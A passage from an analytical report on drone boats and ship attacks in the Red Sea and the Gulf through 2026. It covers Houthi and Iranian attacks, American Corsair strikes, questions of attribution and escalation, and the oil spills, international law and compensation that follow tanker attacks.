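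Two months later, the Houthis attacked two ships that fell within that gap, the Magic Seas and the Eternity C. Israel bombed three Houthi-held ports on the night after the first attack, and the Houthis attacked the second ship within a day. SpaceWar's *Yemen's Huthis say they targeted Red Sea ship with missile* (2025) describes an attack on the tanker Scarlet Ray at the end of August, days after an Israeli strike killed the Houthi prime minister. In late September the group disabled another cargo ship, and warships took the evacuated crew to Djibouti, according to UKMTO (2025). The Houthis announced a halt to their attacks after the Gaza truce in October.

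### The Houthis during the Iran war

The halt lasted until 2026. War between the United States and Iran began on 28 February, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz made the Red Sea the main outlet for Saudi oil. In June the Houthis declared a "complete ban on enemy navigation", and guards on a cargo ship near the Yemeni coast fought off a small boat, according to The National's *Guards on cargo vessel fight off attack from small boat* (2026).

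On 20 July the Houthis declared an embargo on Saudi shipping in response to what they called a Saudi siege of Yemen. Xinhua's *Yemeni patrol boat attacked "by Houthis" in Red Sea, 3 missing* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's state news agency confirmed a hit on one tanker, which caught fire. On 11 August an attack on the small cargo ship Tihamah killed four crew members and two members of a Yemeni force allied with the government. The ministry in Aden blamed three Houthi ballistic missiles, according to Associated Press' *Iranian-backed Houthis kill 6 in attack on vessel* (2026). The Houthis had not claimed the attack when MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) appeared.

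Thirteen days later, MarineLink's *Houthis Attacked Vessel Offshore Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports, a projectile hit the Saudi tanker Amzan about 115 kilometres off Yanbu, Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea oil port. This was much further north than the sinkings of 2024 and 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis claim missile attack on Saudi ship in Red Sea* reports that the Houthis also claimed to have fired missiles at a Saudi military ship and four escorts. Drone boats do not seem to have played a visible part in these attacks, but the campaign had spread to Saudi Arabia, which had largely stopped fighting the Houthis after a truce in 2022.

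### What drove the response

If drone boats had changed the scale of the response, it should have grown after they did their worst damage. It did not.

| Date | What the Houthis had just done | Response | Part played by drone boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Seized one ship and attacked others | Naval escorts | None |
| January 2024 | Launched 21 aerial drones and missiles in one attack | First American and British strikes | One exploded and hit nothing |
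| June 2024 | Sank the Tutor | Strikes continued without a clear change in scale | Decisive |
| July 2024 | Hit Tel Aviv | First Israeli strikes | None |
| March 2025 | Announced a new ban on Israeli ships | Largest American campaign | None |
| July 2025 | Sank two ships in four days | Israeli strikes, but no American ones | Helped disable one ship |

Deaths at sea also do little to explain when new military campaigns began. The panel counted at least four dead seafarers by July 2024, three of whom died when a missile hit the True Confidence that March. Neither that attack nor the sinking of the Tutor led to a new campaign, and the United States did not resume bombing after the deaths on the Eternity C.

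Losses to trade better explain why the strikes began. By January 2024 shipping companies were already sending vessels around Africa, which adds about two weeks to a voyage. Traffic through the Suez Canal eventually fell by 70%, and the average cost of moving a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024. But trade had not recovered when the United States stopped bombing in May 2025, so the limited results of the bombing and the Houthi offer to spare American ships probably mattered more by then.

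Missiles and aerial drones alone would probably have provoked much the same response. Drone boats made it easier for the Houthis to sink ships they had already decided to attack, some of which they could have sunk with placed explosive charges.

### Tracing the weapons to Iran

Much of the evidence that Iran arms the Houthis comes from dhows, the traditional cargo boats that smugglers use. American forces boarded one off Somalia on 11 January 2024 and found missile engines, guidance systems and warheads. Two Navy SEALs died in the operation. American officials said the captain had lived in Iran for about two years and that the dhow had refuelled at an Iranian naval base. On 28 January, American forces found parts of an underwater drone on another dhow.

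The UN experts inspected seized parts and debris from weapons the Houthis had fired. They compared models, markings, serial numbers and quality-control stickers with those on Iranian equipment, and found strong similarities for 53 items. Matching stickers suggest that the parts themselves came from the same factory. The underwater drone's nose cone resembled one that the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard had presented in 2022, which suggests that somebody passed on a design.

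The evidence is weaker for drone boats. The panel's long list of weapons that the Houthis could not make without foreign help includes underwater drones but no drone boats. An earlier UN report, summarised by TRENDS MENA, found that the Houthis assembled most of their explosive boats themselves, using engines and electronics bought through intermediaries in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. Parts like these do not identify one government as the supplier.

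Training may link the Houthis to Iran more clearly than parts do. Confidential sources told the panel that 200 Houthi fighters had trained at a Revolutionary Guard naval academy on the Caspian Sea in 2020. The panel does not say whether they learned to operate drone boats, and outsiders cannot check its sources.

Iran admits supporting the Houthis politically but denies helping them obtain arms. When the panel asked about 31 small arms that resembled Iranian models, Iran replied that they differed from its own products. It also declined to host the experts in July 2024, citing its presidential election. Some Iranian officials have admitted more, including Rostam Qasemi, a Revolutionary Guard general, who told Russia Today in 2021 that Iran had military advisers in Yemen and had supplied technology for making weapons. His account fits the evidence about locally built boats better than the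 official denial does.

### Why a supplier is harder to punish

The Houthis usually claim their attacks and launch them from territory they openly control, so the United States could find radars, launch sites and storage depots to bomb. Suppliers, however, can hide behind smugglers and commercial freight. In November 2024 officials in Aden opened a container from China declared as 592 cartons of school supplies for about 50 companies. They found receivers for ships' AIS signals, which could help an attacker find targets. The panel notes that the person named on such shipping papers often does not own the goods.

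Investigators who trace weapons past the smugglers to a supplier still have to show what the supplier intended. A Houthi politician said in 2023 that Iran had guided its regional allies but that Houthi leaders had decided to seize the Galaxy Leader. Confidential sources told the panel that an Iranian general supervised Houthi naval forces, which would make Iran's role much closer to command. The difference matters legally. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that arming rebels is not by itself an armed attack, so does not entitle the victim to strike the supplier in self-defence.

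The Security Council can impose sanctions for supplying arms, but its panel of investigators depends on governments that may not want the suppliers identified. The panel began work in 2025 without an arms expert, and the American delegate complained that one Council member was blocking the appointment, according to a United Nations meeting summary. The expert started work in October, after the panel had submitted its report. Governments, companies and other bodies had left 63% of the panel's letters unanswered. In November 2025 the Council extended the panel's mandate and asked it to report on parts with both civilian and military uses, according to another United Nations summary.

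Force against a supplier also risks a larger war. In March 2025 President Trump said he would treat every shot the Houthis fired as Iran's, but two months later he accepted a truce that placed no obligation on Iran. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026, and almost six months later the Houthis were still attacking tankers. They probably had weapons in stock and workshops that could keep building boats and drones, so attacking the supplier may do little at first to protect ships.

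## Iranian and American drone boats in the Gulf in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then announced that it was closing the Strait of Hormuz. The strait is the only sea route out of the Gulf and had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. On 1 March a drone boat hit a tanker off Oman, and in July the United States used drone boats as weapons for the first time. But drone boats account for only a few of the known attacks in this war, and aircraft, missiles, aerial drones and mines did most of the damage.

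### A tanker off Oman

The tanker MKD Vyom was sailing off Muscat, Oman, with more than 59,000 tonnes of cargo when a drone boat hit it just above the waterline. The explosion set fire to the engine room and killed an Indian sailor there. A Panama-flagged merchant ship evacuated the other 21 people on board. The tanker's managers at first suspected a projectile, but UKMTO confirmed the next day that a drone boat had hit the ship.

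Oman's Maritime Security Centre gave the tanker's position and tonnage and the survivors' nationalities, and blamed the attack on an "unmanned boat", according to Oman Observer's *Oil tanker attacked off Muscat coast, one crew member killed* (2026). It did not say who had sent the boat or where it had come from. Oman lies across the strait from Iran and often mediates in the region, as it did between the United States and the Houthis in 2025. It probably did not want to accuse a neighbour it might soon have to mediate with, so its silence does not show that it doubted who was responsible.

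*Iranian Kamikaze Drone Boat Makes First Successful Strike Of War* (Altman, 2026) cites the security firm Ambrey, which said the boat was Iranian. Ten days after the attack, Bryan-Low (2026) reported that Reuters could not determine who was responsible and that Iran's mission to the United Nations had not immediately answered its questions. Iran is still by far the most likely attacker. The day after the attack, an adviser to the Guard's commander threatened to set fire to any ship that tried to pass through the strait, and Iran had earlier shown naval drones at military displays.

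### Boats in an Iraqi port

On 5 March a small vessel hit the Sonangol Namibe, a crude oil tanker anchored near the Iraqi port of Khor al Zubair. The 23 crew members were unhurt. The company that represents the ship would not say what had hit it, but online footage shows what looks like a speedboat hitting the ship's side and exploding. Two specialists who spoke to Reuters thought it was a naval drone. One of them, Robert Peters of Ambrey, blamed Iran, partly because the Revolutionary Guard had said a day earlier that it had hit an American tanker in the northern Gulf. The Guard's statement mentioned missiles, so it is weak evidence for an attack by boat.

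On the night of 11 March, the Safesea Vishnu was anchored in Khor al Zubair, loading naphtha, a flammable petroleum liquid, from another tanker. Two unmanned boats full of explosives rammed it, according to an early assessment by its American owner, the Safesea Group. *US-owned tanker attacked near Iraq was hit by unmanned boats* (Baertlein, 2026) reports that the 28 crew members had no time to launch the lifeboats and jumped into the water. One died. Safesea called the attack "deliberate and calculated", and port, security and risk companies said the boats appeared to be Iranian.

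The other tanker, the Zefyros, also caught fire, and rescuers evacuated all 23 of its crew. The ship's manager said a projectile had hit it, but IMO's *Highlighted (confirmed) incidents in the Strait of Hormuz and the Middle East* (2026), a register kept by the United Nations' shipping agency, lists the fire as collateral damage from the attack on the Safesea Vishnu.

The register lists 18 incidents for the first 19 days of March. Drone boats probably caused four of them, counting the Zefyros, and two of the seven confirmed deaths among seafarers. The deadliest attack killed four people on the Mussafah 2 on 6 March, and the register does not specify the weapon. Lists like this may miss some drone boats. For example, MarineLink's *How Many Ships have been Attacked in the Gulf* (2026), published on 31 March, still attributes the hit on the MKD Vyom to a projectile, four weeks after UKMTO corrected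 this.

### American boats on patrol

On 26 March the US military confirmed for the first time that it was using drone boats in an active conflict. The boats were GARCs, five-metre craft built by the Maryland company BlackSea. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) quotes a spokesman for Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, as saying that they had patrolled for over 450 hours and covered more than 2,200 nautical miles (4,100 kilometres). Their average speed was therefore about five knots, which suits surveillance rather than pursuit. Jeans found no sign that the United States had used drone boats to attack. The spokesman would not comment on test failures, which included a boat that had recently become inoperable in the region.

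In late March the Navy also began using a larger boat there, the Corsair, made by the Texas company Saronic. It is 7.3 metres long, and Saronic advertises a top speed of 35 knots and a payload of 450 kilograms. Task Force 59, the Navy unit in Bahrain that tests uncrewed vessels and artificial intelligence, operates the boat. Iran briefly seized some of the unit's drones in 2022.

On 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Neutral ships could still sail to and from other countries' ports, but American forces could stop and search them, according to an advisory from JMIC (2026). By 18 June American forces had turned back more than 140 ships and disabled nine that did not comply, according to CENTCOM. Its figures do not show whether drone boats helped enforce the blockade.

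An American Apache helicopter went down off Oman on 8 June, and President Trump said Iranian forces had shot it down. The two crew members spent about two hours in the water before a Corsair drone boat picked them up and carried them to a place where a helicopter could hoist them aboard. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* calls this the first known rescue of its kind. Forces News reports that American jets then bombed Iranian air defence and radar sites near the strait in response to the loss of the helicopter. The United States retaliated even though no airmen had been killed or captured, but it is impossible to know whether it would have hit harder without the rescue.

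Diplomacy continued after the incident, and on 17 June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum that extended the ceasefire by 60 days to leave time to negotiate an end to the war. The United States lifted its blockade in exchange for Iran reopening the strait.

### Three boats at Bandar Abbas

The agreement lasted less than a month. On 7 July UKMTO reported that an aerial drone had hit a tanker near the strait. *Drone Attack Reported in Third Strike on Tankers Near Strait of Hormuz* (Schuler, 2026) describes it as the third tanker attacked there. CENTCOM blamed Iran for the tanker attacks. *US uses drone boats for first time in latest Iran strikes* (Schogol, 2026) reports hundreds of American attacks on more than 300 targets within a week.

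On 12 July, as part of this campaign, three Corsairs carrying explosives hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base. In the same wave, fighter aircraft, warships and one-way aerial drones attacked dozens of other targets, including air defences, coastal radars and small boats. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) claims that the strikes reduced Iran's ability to attack merchant ships, but gives no details of damage or casualties.

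The accompanying video appears to show a Corsair heading for a Ghadir-class midget submarine that was out of the water on a dock. Altman (2026), in *Kamikaze Drone Boats Used By U.S. In Combat For The First Time*, is surprised that Iran had any of these submarines left after so many air strikes on the base. He also finds it odd that the United States did not use drone boats at the start of the war, when there were many more targets on the coast, and suggests that the Pentagon was still catching up with weapons that others had used for years.

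The next day Trump announced that he was restoring the blockade and would charge 20% on all cargo shipped through the strait. He blamed Iran for breaking the deal and told Fox News, "Every time they send a drone, we hit them very hard." He also threatened to bomb power plants and bridges unless Iran resumed negotiations, according to *Iran-linked vessels pass through Hormuz ahead of US blockade* (Tan, 2026).

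On 14 July Oman reported that attacks on three more tankers off its coast had left one sailor dead and three missing. Oman Observer's *Three Oil Tankers targeted in successive attacks Off Omani Coast* (2026) reports that the Maritime Security Centre again did not name an attacker, and this time did not name the weapon. American strikes continued into late July, and one CENTCOM video title refers to a 13th night.

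### Rival blockades

By mid-August traffic through the Strait of Hormuz had almost stopped. Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* that the United States said it could keep up its blockade indefinitely, and that Iran attacked ships it accused of passing without permission. In the autumn shipowners became more willing to load oil inside the Gulf, because a tanker there could earn more than $1 million a day.

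Attacks then rose sharply. By October 23, the month already had the most attacks on record, according to data from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, cited in Adomaitis's *Ship attacks in Strait of Hormuz hit record high in October* (2026). MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Ship Attacks Reach New High in October* (2026) reports that attacks had damaged more than 30 supertankers since the war began, about 3.5% of the world's supertanker fleet. Attacks probably rose partly because more ships risked the passage.

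In early November the United States carried out what it called defensive strikes on the Iranian island of Qeshm, and the attacks on ships continued. *IMO Confirms More Than 150 Ship Incidents* (Schuler, 2026) gives monthly totals of 15 in September, 34 in October and 24 in November. By 3 December the IMO had confirmed 151 incidents and 26 seafarer deaths since the start of the war. Traffic in late November was still about 65% below its pre-war level, even with American military help.

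The latest reports mostly concern mines and unidentified projectiles. On 1 December the Revolutionary Guard's navy said that three tankers had hit mines on a route it had not approved. The Jerusalem Post's *Three oil tankers sink in Hormuz* describes explosions and fires but no sinkings, and warns that the Guard's reports do not always match those of maritime security agencies. A Guard navy official said the same day that the navy would soon carry out plans to counter the blockade, but gave no details. Dominican Republic Post's *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait of Hormuz and what's next?* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, quotes the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council as saying that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, including the lifting of sanctions.

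### Whether the boats raised the level of violence

No drone boat attack stands out as a turning point. When a drone boat hit the MKD Vyom, the Guard had already declared the strait closed, and at least three other ships were hit at about the same time. The United States was already trying to destroy Iran's navy, which Trump called a core aim of the war.

The attacks around Khor al Zubair can more plausibly be called escalation, because they took place in the waters of Iraq, which was neither one of the states that had started the war nor the state they had attacked. But projectiles had already hit a tanker at berth in Bahrain, so the boats extended a pattern that other weapons had begun. The American response to the boats was, if anything, cautious. Two days after the attack on the Safesea Vishnu, Baertlein reported that the US Navy was still refusing the shipping industry's almost daily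 requests for escorts because it considered the risk too high.

The Corsairs used at Bandar Abbas were a new weapon, but American aircraft had been bombing the base since March. The attacks on three tankers two days after the Corsairs were used could have been retaliation, but it is impossible to tell for what, because in the meantime the United States had also bombed dozens of other sites and announced a blockade. Iran had also been attacking tankers before the Corsairs were used.

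The American reprisals in June and July followed the loss of a crewed helicopter and attacks on tankers, at least one of them by an aerial drone. The two blockades did far more to widen the war than any drone boat, and neither depended on them.

This judgement is less certain for attacks in which nobody identified the weapon. The Stolt Magnesium, one of the tankers hit on 14 July, had an explosion and fire in its engine room, much like the MKD Vyom, but a missile or an aerial drone can cause the same damage. Drone boats may also have helped Iran keep attacking ships after the United States had destroyed much of Iran's navy, which would make the war longer without making any single exchange more violent. Peters told Reuters that drone boats can carry more explosives than aerial drones and can leave a ship unable to move.

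### Who steered the boats

CENTCOM's statement on Bandar Abbas gives the type of boats used, their number and what they hit, but not whether a person steered them, who approved the target, or whether anyone could have called off the attack. It also does not mention the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. About the June rescue, the spokesman said only that the Corsair was "operated by" Task Force 59, and did not explain how the unit controlled the boat.

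Saronic's co-founder, Rob Lehman, declined to discuss the Corsair's missions in the region with Altman. The company advertises that the boat can carry out a mission "with minimal human interaction" and can find, follow and intercept targets by itself where communications fail. TWZ reports that human operators stay in the loop over a data link. gCaptain (2026) says the boat can work either autonomously or under remote supervision, and calls the strike the first American use of autonomous maritime systems in combat. "Autonomous" is accurate for the type of boat, but does not show that the boats operated autonomously on 12 July.

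The targets are a better clue to how autonomous the boats were. A maintenance facility does not move, so planners could have picked it days earlier and given the boats its coordinates, much as they would for a cruise missile. In that case people chose the target even if software did all the steering. It is less clear how the midget submarine was targeted. An operator may have spotted it on camera, planners may have known it was there, or software may have recognised its shape. Only the last would come close to full autonomy in attack. Another camera filmed the Corsair from outside, but whoever was watching may not have been able to stop the boat.

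Earlier American practice suggests human control. When a drone boat first fired live weapons in the Middle East, in an October 2023 exercise, a person ashore supervised it, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys GARC Drone Boats for First Combat Patrols Against Iran*. But that test took place nearly three years before the July strikes and does not establish how the Navy controlled the boats in July. Jamming around an Iranian naval base would also have given the Navy a reason to rely less on a data link.

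Even less is known about how Iran's boats found their targets. The MKD Vyom was moving, so a person or a sensor must have corrected the boat's course. The tankers at Khor al Zubair were at anchor, and a boat sent to a fixed position would have hit whatever ship was there.

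## Oil spills from attacked ships: the Sounion, the Aframax Rio and others

An attack on a loaded tanker may cause anything from a burnt deck to a spill of tens of thousands of tonnes, and the type of weapon explains only part of the difference. The Houthis came close to causing one of the largest tanker spills on record when they attacked the Sounion, although no drone boat is known to have hit the ship. In 2026, an unexplained explosion led to a slick of several hundred square kilometres off Oman.

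### How a hit becomes a spill

The risk of a large spill depends most on what the ship is carrying. Crude tankers usually carry oil one way and return with seawater in their ballast tanks. The Kairos and the Virat were on the empty leg when Ukrainian drone boats hit them in November 2025, so the main oil that could leak was their own fuel. A large ship can still hold a thousand tonnes or more of heavy fuel oil, mostly near the engine room at the stern, where drone boats often strike. Empty cargo tanks may also hold flammable vapour, so an empty tanker is a greater danger to its crew than to the sea.

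The position of the hole also matters, because oil floats on seawater. If a rock pierces a tanker's bottom, oil escapes only until the pressure inside the tank matches the pressure of the sea outside. Drone boats hit the side at the waterline. A hole in the side just below the waterline can release more oil, because water flows in, sinks to the bottom of the tank and pushes the oil up and out. International design rules therefore generally assume that a tank with a breached side loses all its oil.

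Damage to the Aframax Rio may be limited to one or two tanks. The ship has 10 to 15 separate cargo compartments, according to a Greenpeace analysis in The Insider's *Greenpeace warns of oil spill threat following Aframax Rio tanker fire* (2026). With 100,000 tonnes aboard, each would hold roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

Large tankers now have double hulls, two steel skins about two metres apart. Governments required them after the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, to prevent spills from groundings and low-speed collisions. The gap absorbs some of an explosion's energy, but several hundred kilograms of explosive detonated against the outer skin can probably tear through both skins.

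Fire burns off some of the oil that would otherwise spread, but it also weakens the hull and drives away the crew who could run the pumps. The outcome then depends on whether salvors can reach the ship, tow it and pump its cargo into another vessel. They need calm weather, some assurance that nobody will shoot at them and a port that will accept a leaking ship. The danger can return even after a rescue, as it did in November 2026, when a tanker damaged by a Russian attack two months earlier broke free of its tow, according to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Damaged by Russian Attack Breaks Towline Prompting SAR Operation* (2026).

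### Five damaged ships

| Ship | What hit it | Cargo | Reported slick | Cargo lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubymar, February 2024 | Missile | About 21,000 tonnes of fertiliser | About 29 km long | All of it, with the ship |
| Sounion, August 2024 | Projectiles, then explosives that boarders placed | About 150,000 tonnes of crude | No major slick | Little or none, apart from what burned |
| Arctic Metagaz, March 2026 | Probably a drone boat | About 62,000 tonnes of liquefied gas | No reliable figure | Unknown |
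| Caroline Bezengi, June 2026 | Unexplained blast | 800,000 to 1 million barrels of crude | 390 to over 2,000 sq km | Unknown |
| Aframax Rio, October 2026 | Drone boats | At least 94,000 tonnes of crude | 8 sq km, then 25 sq km | Unknown |

Nobody appears to have published a measured volume of oil for any of these leaks. The slick sizes are estimates, mostly from satellite images.

### The Sounion and the Exxon Valdez

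On 21 August 2024, men in small boats fired on the Sounion, a Greek tanker carrying Iraqi crude, west of Hodeidah, and several projectiles hit it. The ship caught fire and lost engine power. A French destroyer evacuated all 29 people aboard the next day and destroyed a drone boat on the way. Houthi fighters then boarded the abandoned ship, set off charges on its deck and published a video of it.

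The Sounion's deck burned for weeks, but nearly all the cargo stayed in the ship. The charges had apparently opened the tops of the tanks, so oil burned at the openings instead of pouring out the side. American officials said in late August 2024 that the ship seemed to be leaking, while the European Union's naval mission, which had warships nearby, reported no spill. The Houthis agreed to let tugs approach. Salvors abandoned a first attempt as too dangerous, then towed the ship north in mid-September under naval escort and put out the fires. By January 2025 they had removed the cargo.

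Press reports often compared the Sounion, which was carrying about 150,000 tonnes of oil, with the Exxon Valdez, which spilled about 37,000 tonnes. The Exxon Valdez lost roughly a fifth of the 180,000 or so tonnes it had aboard. The same share of the Sounion's cargo would have been about 31,000 tonnes, slightly less than the Alaska spill. But the Sounion was burning with nobody aboard and might have broken up, so it could have lost its whole cargo, about four times what the Exxon Valdez spilled.

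The Houthis' decision to let the tugs through probably did more to prevent a spill than the double hull. They may have been protecting themselves, since much of the oil could have drifted onto coasts they controlled.

### Fertiliser and gas

The Rubymar was not rescued. After a missile hit the ship on 18 February 2024, the crew left and it took on water for almost two weeks before sinking. CENTCOM reported an 18-mile (29-kilometre) slick, presumably of its fuel. The ship's fertiliser cargo may cause longer-lasting harm. Fertiliser can feed algal blooms, which use up oxygen when they decay and can harm coral. How quickly it escapes depends on the condition of the holds. No published survey of the wreck appears to have measured these effects.

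The Arctic Metagaz carried liquefied natural gas, which is stored at about −162°C. Leaked gas boils off and leaves no slick, but the ship's fuel can. Russia blamed the attack on Ukrainian uncrewed boats launched from Libya, and the French broadcaster RFI concluded that a Magura V5 had hit the engine room. Other accounts mentioned only a drone or relied on anonymous sources. In mid-March 2026 the ship was adrift south-east of Malta, listing badly, with large holes in its side.

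The climate damage depends on how much of the gas burned. Burning all 62,000 tonnes would produce about 170,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Releasing it unburnt would cause as much warming over a century as roughly 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, because methane traps far more heat. The fire therefore probably reduced the climate damage, but it is not publicly known how much gas burned and how much escaped.

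### The Aframax Rio

The attack on the Aframax Rio is the better documented of the two in which drone boats probably did the damage. Several boats hit the tanker off Sochi on 6 October 2026 while it was carrying Russian crude to India. According to *Tanker catches fire following suspected drone strike in Black Sea off Russia* (Xavier, 2026), footage showed a fire around the central cargo tanks that spread towards the stern, and later oil burning on the water. All 23 crew members got off safely.

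The Maritime Executive's *Greenpeace Warns of Environmental Fallout From Tanker Attack in Black Sea* (2026) reports that the smoke died down in less than 24 hours. Greenpeace argued that the ship's fuel had burned and not its cargo, since 100,000 tonnes of crude would have burned for days. It said a cargo fire would also have spread from tank to tank with visible explosions, and that the hull looked intact from above. Footage of flames amidships is some evidence against this, because tankers usually keep their fuel further aft.

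Figures from November mostly support Greenpeace. According to BlackSeaNews, salvors had pumped 40,400 tonnes into another tanker and about 53,600 tonnes were still aboard. The total, about 94,000 tonnes, is close to a full load for a ship of this class. However, outsiders cannot rule out the loss of a few thousand tonnes, as much as one compartment might leak, without knowing how much the ship had loaded.

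Russian officials contradicted one another about the pollution. The transport ministry said that oil was burning on the sea, while the public health ministry said that it had detected no pollution. The authorities reopened beaches on 8 October, and a day later Greenpeace said that the slick had grown, according to The Moscow Times' *Oil Slick Expands Near Sochi After Tanker Fire, Greenpeace Says* (2026). An environmental inspector told Vesti that there was no threat of a spill, but the port captain of Novorossiysk, where tugs had taken the tanker, soon ordered its owner to prevent one. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Владельца танкера "Афрамакс Рио" обязали устранить риски против разлива нефти* (2026) reports that the ship had no crew, power or working pumps, that nobody was checking the hull for leaks, and that the ship could drift in a storm.

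According to Greenpeace figures in The Insider's *Oil slick from Aframax Rio tanker fire off the coast of Sochi* (2026), the slick covered 8 square kilometres on 7 October and 25 a day later. Area is a poor guide to volume because oil can spread until it is thinner than a soap film. Crews of European pollution-control aircraft use a colour code to estimate thickness. By that code, a square kilometre of silvery sheen holds 40 to 300 litres, and a square kilometre of metallic-looking oil holds 5,000 to 50,000. The 25 square kilometres could therefore contain from one tonne to more than a thousand, and thick patches would add to that.

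Oil also appeared on the shore near Novorossiysk. Officials said it had not come from the tanker, although they were still testing samples. EconoTimes' *Greenpeace Satellite Analysis Shows Slick After Black Sea Tanker Fire* (2026) found no published test results by 22 October. For comparison, it cites the December 2024 accident in the Kerch Strait, in which two Russian tankers broke up in a storm and lost an estimated 2,400 to 5,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil.

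### The slick off Oman

The Caroline Bezengi shows how much worse the outcome can be when salvors arrive late. The 25-year-old tanker had loaded at Novorossiysk and reported trouble off Yemen on 8 June 2026, after what security sources thought was a blast. No public evidence shows whether a drone, a mine or something else caused the suspected blast. The ship ran aground on 30 June near the Hallaniyat Islands, an Omani nature reserve. *Salvage team boards stricken tanker Caroline Bezengi* (Harding, 2026) reports that the monsoon delayed the salvage and that a team was aboard by 13 August.

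*Hallaniyat oil slick spreads across 600sq km* (Ameerudheen, 2026) reports that Greenpeace estimated the slick at 45 square kilometres up to 26 July, 150 on 2 August and 600 by 4 August. Reuters' *Oman Says Massive Oil Spill from Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) gives the government's figure of 390 on 10 August. On 12 August John Amos of SkyTruth, a group that monitors pollution by satellite, put it at more than 2,000. Greenpeace gave 1,300 on 13 August, according to *Huge oil spill off the coast of Oman* (El Sirgany, 2026). Analysts can differ this much if some count only thick oil and others include thin sheen. Oman also had a reason to prefer a low figure, because it was reassuring people about its desalination plants and tourist sites.

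Amos warned that the ship could lose its entire cargo, which he put at 40 to 50 million gallons, in a spill that would rival the Exxon Valdez. MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026) gives the cargo as 800,000 barrels, or about 34 million gallons, which is still three times the 11 million gallons that the Exxon Valdez spilled.

The ecological reports mostly describe what was at risk. Arab News' *Endangered whales, turtles at risk as Oman oil spill reaches coast* (2026) lists Arabian Sea humpback whales, hawksbill turtles and seabirds as threatened, which does not show how many animals died. Oman's environment agency confirmed on 12 August that oil had begun to reach the coast and said that 40 kilometres near Ras Madraka, as well as Masirah Island, could be affected. Tony Gutierrez, a microbiologist at Heriot-Watt University, told Reuters that oil does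 much more harm in shallow water and on shore, and that remnants of the Exxon Valdez spill were still present ten years later.

### Why the environmental rules rarely apply

The strictest environmental rules of war are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 35(3) prohibits methods of warfare that are intended, or may be expected, to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment". Article 55 requires care to prevent such damage and forbids attacks on the environment as reprisals. Unlike Article 35(3), Article 55 covers fighting at sea only where the fighting may affect civilians or their property on land, such as a fishing village or a desalination plant.

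The threshold is high because the damage must meet all three conditions. Several delegations that negotiated the text understood "long-term" to mean decades. They had the American use of herbicides in Vietnam in mind and did not want to outlaw ordinary battlefield damage. The 1976 ENMOD treaty has a lower threshold. It joins almost the same three words with "or", and its negotiators agreed that a few months was long enough. However, it covers only the manipulation of natural processes as a weapon, such as setting off a tsunami, so it would not apply to blowing a hole in a tanker.

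Iraqi forces released several million barrels of oil into the Gulf in 1991. Iraq had not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and the Pentagon concluded that the protocol's environmental rules would probably not have covered its actions anyway. An attack on a single tanker would very likely fall below the protocol's threshold too, especially as that threshold depends on the damage the attacker could expect beforehand. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, while the United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it.

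The ordinary rule of proportionality is more useful. An attacker may not cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and many lawyers count damage to fisheries and coasts as civilian harm. The rule has no fixed threshold, so a commander could break it with a much smaller spill, but it also leaves much more to the commander's judgement.

The law of the sea adds little protection against such spills. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to protect the marine environment, but article 236 exempts warships and other state vessels on non-commercial service. States need only ensure that these vessels comply as far as is reasonable and practicable. The exemption therefore covers a navy's drone boat even if the boat does not legally count as a warship. It does not cover the tanker that the drone hits, and article 221 lets a threatened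 coastal state act beyond its territorial waters to limit pollution from a damaged ship.

### Who pays after an act of war

After an ordinary tanker spill, the shipowner's compulsory insurance pays first. The IOPC Funds, an intergovernmental body that oil importers finance, then cover further claims up to a total of somewhat under $300 million in most member states. Neither has to pay for damage that results from an act of war. The Funds told Reuters that this was why they would not contribute to the clean-up off Oman.

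The Funds' refusal to pay is harsh on Oman, which was not fighting in any of the wars that might explain the blast. The refusal is also open to challenge, because the treaty requires the Funds to prove that an act of war caused the damage. So far nobody has claimed responsibility for the blast or publicly established its cause. If it was sabotage unconnected with a war, the owner might escape liability, but the Funds would still have to pay. Attribution may therefore determine who pays for the clean-up as well as who faces retaliation.

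The owner is unlikely to make up the difference. The Caroline Bezengi had no recognised Western insurance, and Cameroon had removed it from its register in June. Reuters could not immediately reach the owner or the manager, which appear to be based in China. The shadow tankers that Ukraine attacks are often the least likely to have an insurer who will pay, so the cost falls on whichever country's coast the oil reaches. Compensation is weaker still for fuel spilled from cargo ships such as the Rubymar, which is covered by a separate treaty with the same exemption for war and no international fund.

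Salvors normally earn a share of the value they save, so they stand to earn much more from rescuing a tanker full of crude than a wreck full of wet fertiliser. Russia's Marine Rescue Service is claiming about 754 million roubles for the Aframax Rio, or 10% of its $90 million valuation of the cargo, and a court has seized the oil still aboard.

A state that attacks unlawfully owes compensation, but victims can rarely collect it. The main exception followed the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council held Iraq liable for environmental damage and a UN commission awarded about $5 billion for it, paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Russia and the United States could veto any similar measure against themselves.

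### Whether software could weigh the risk

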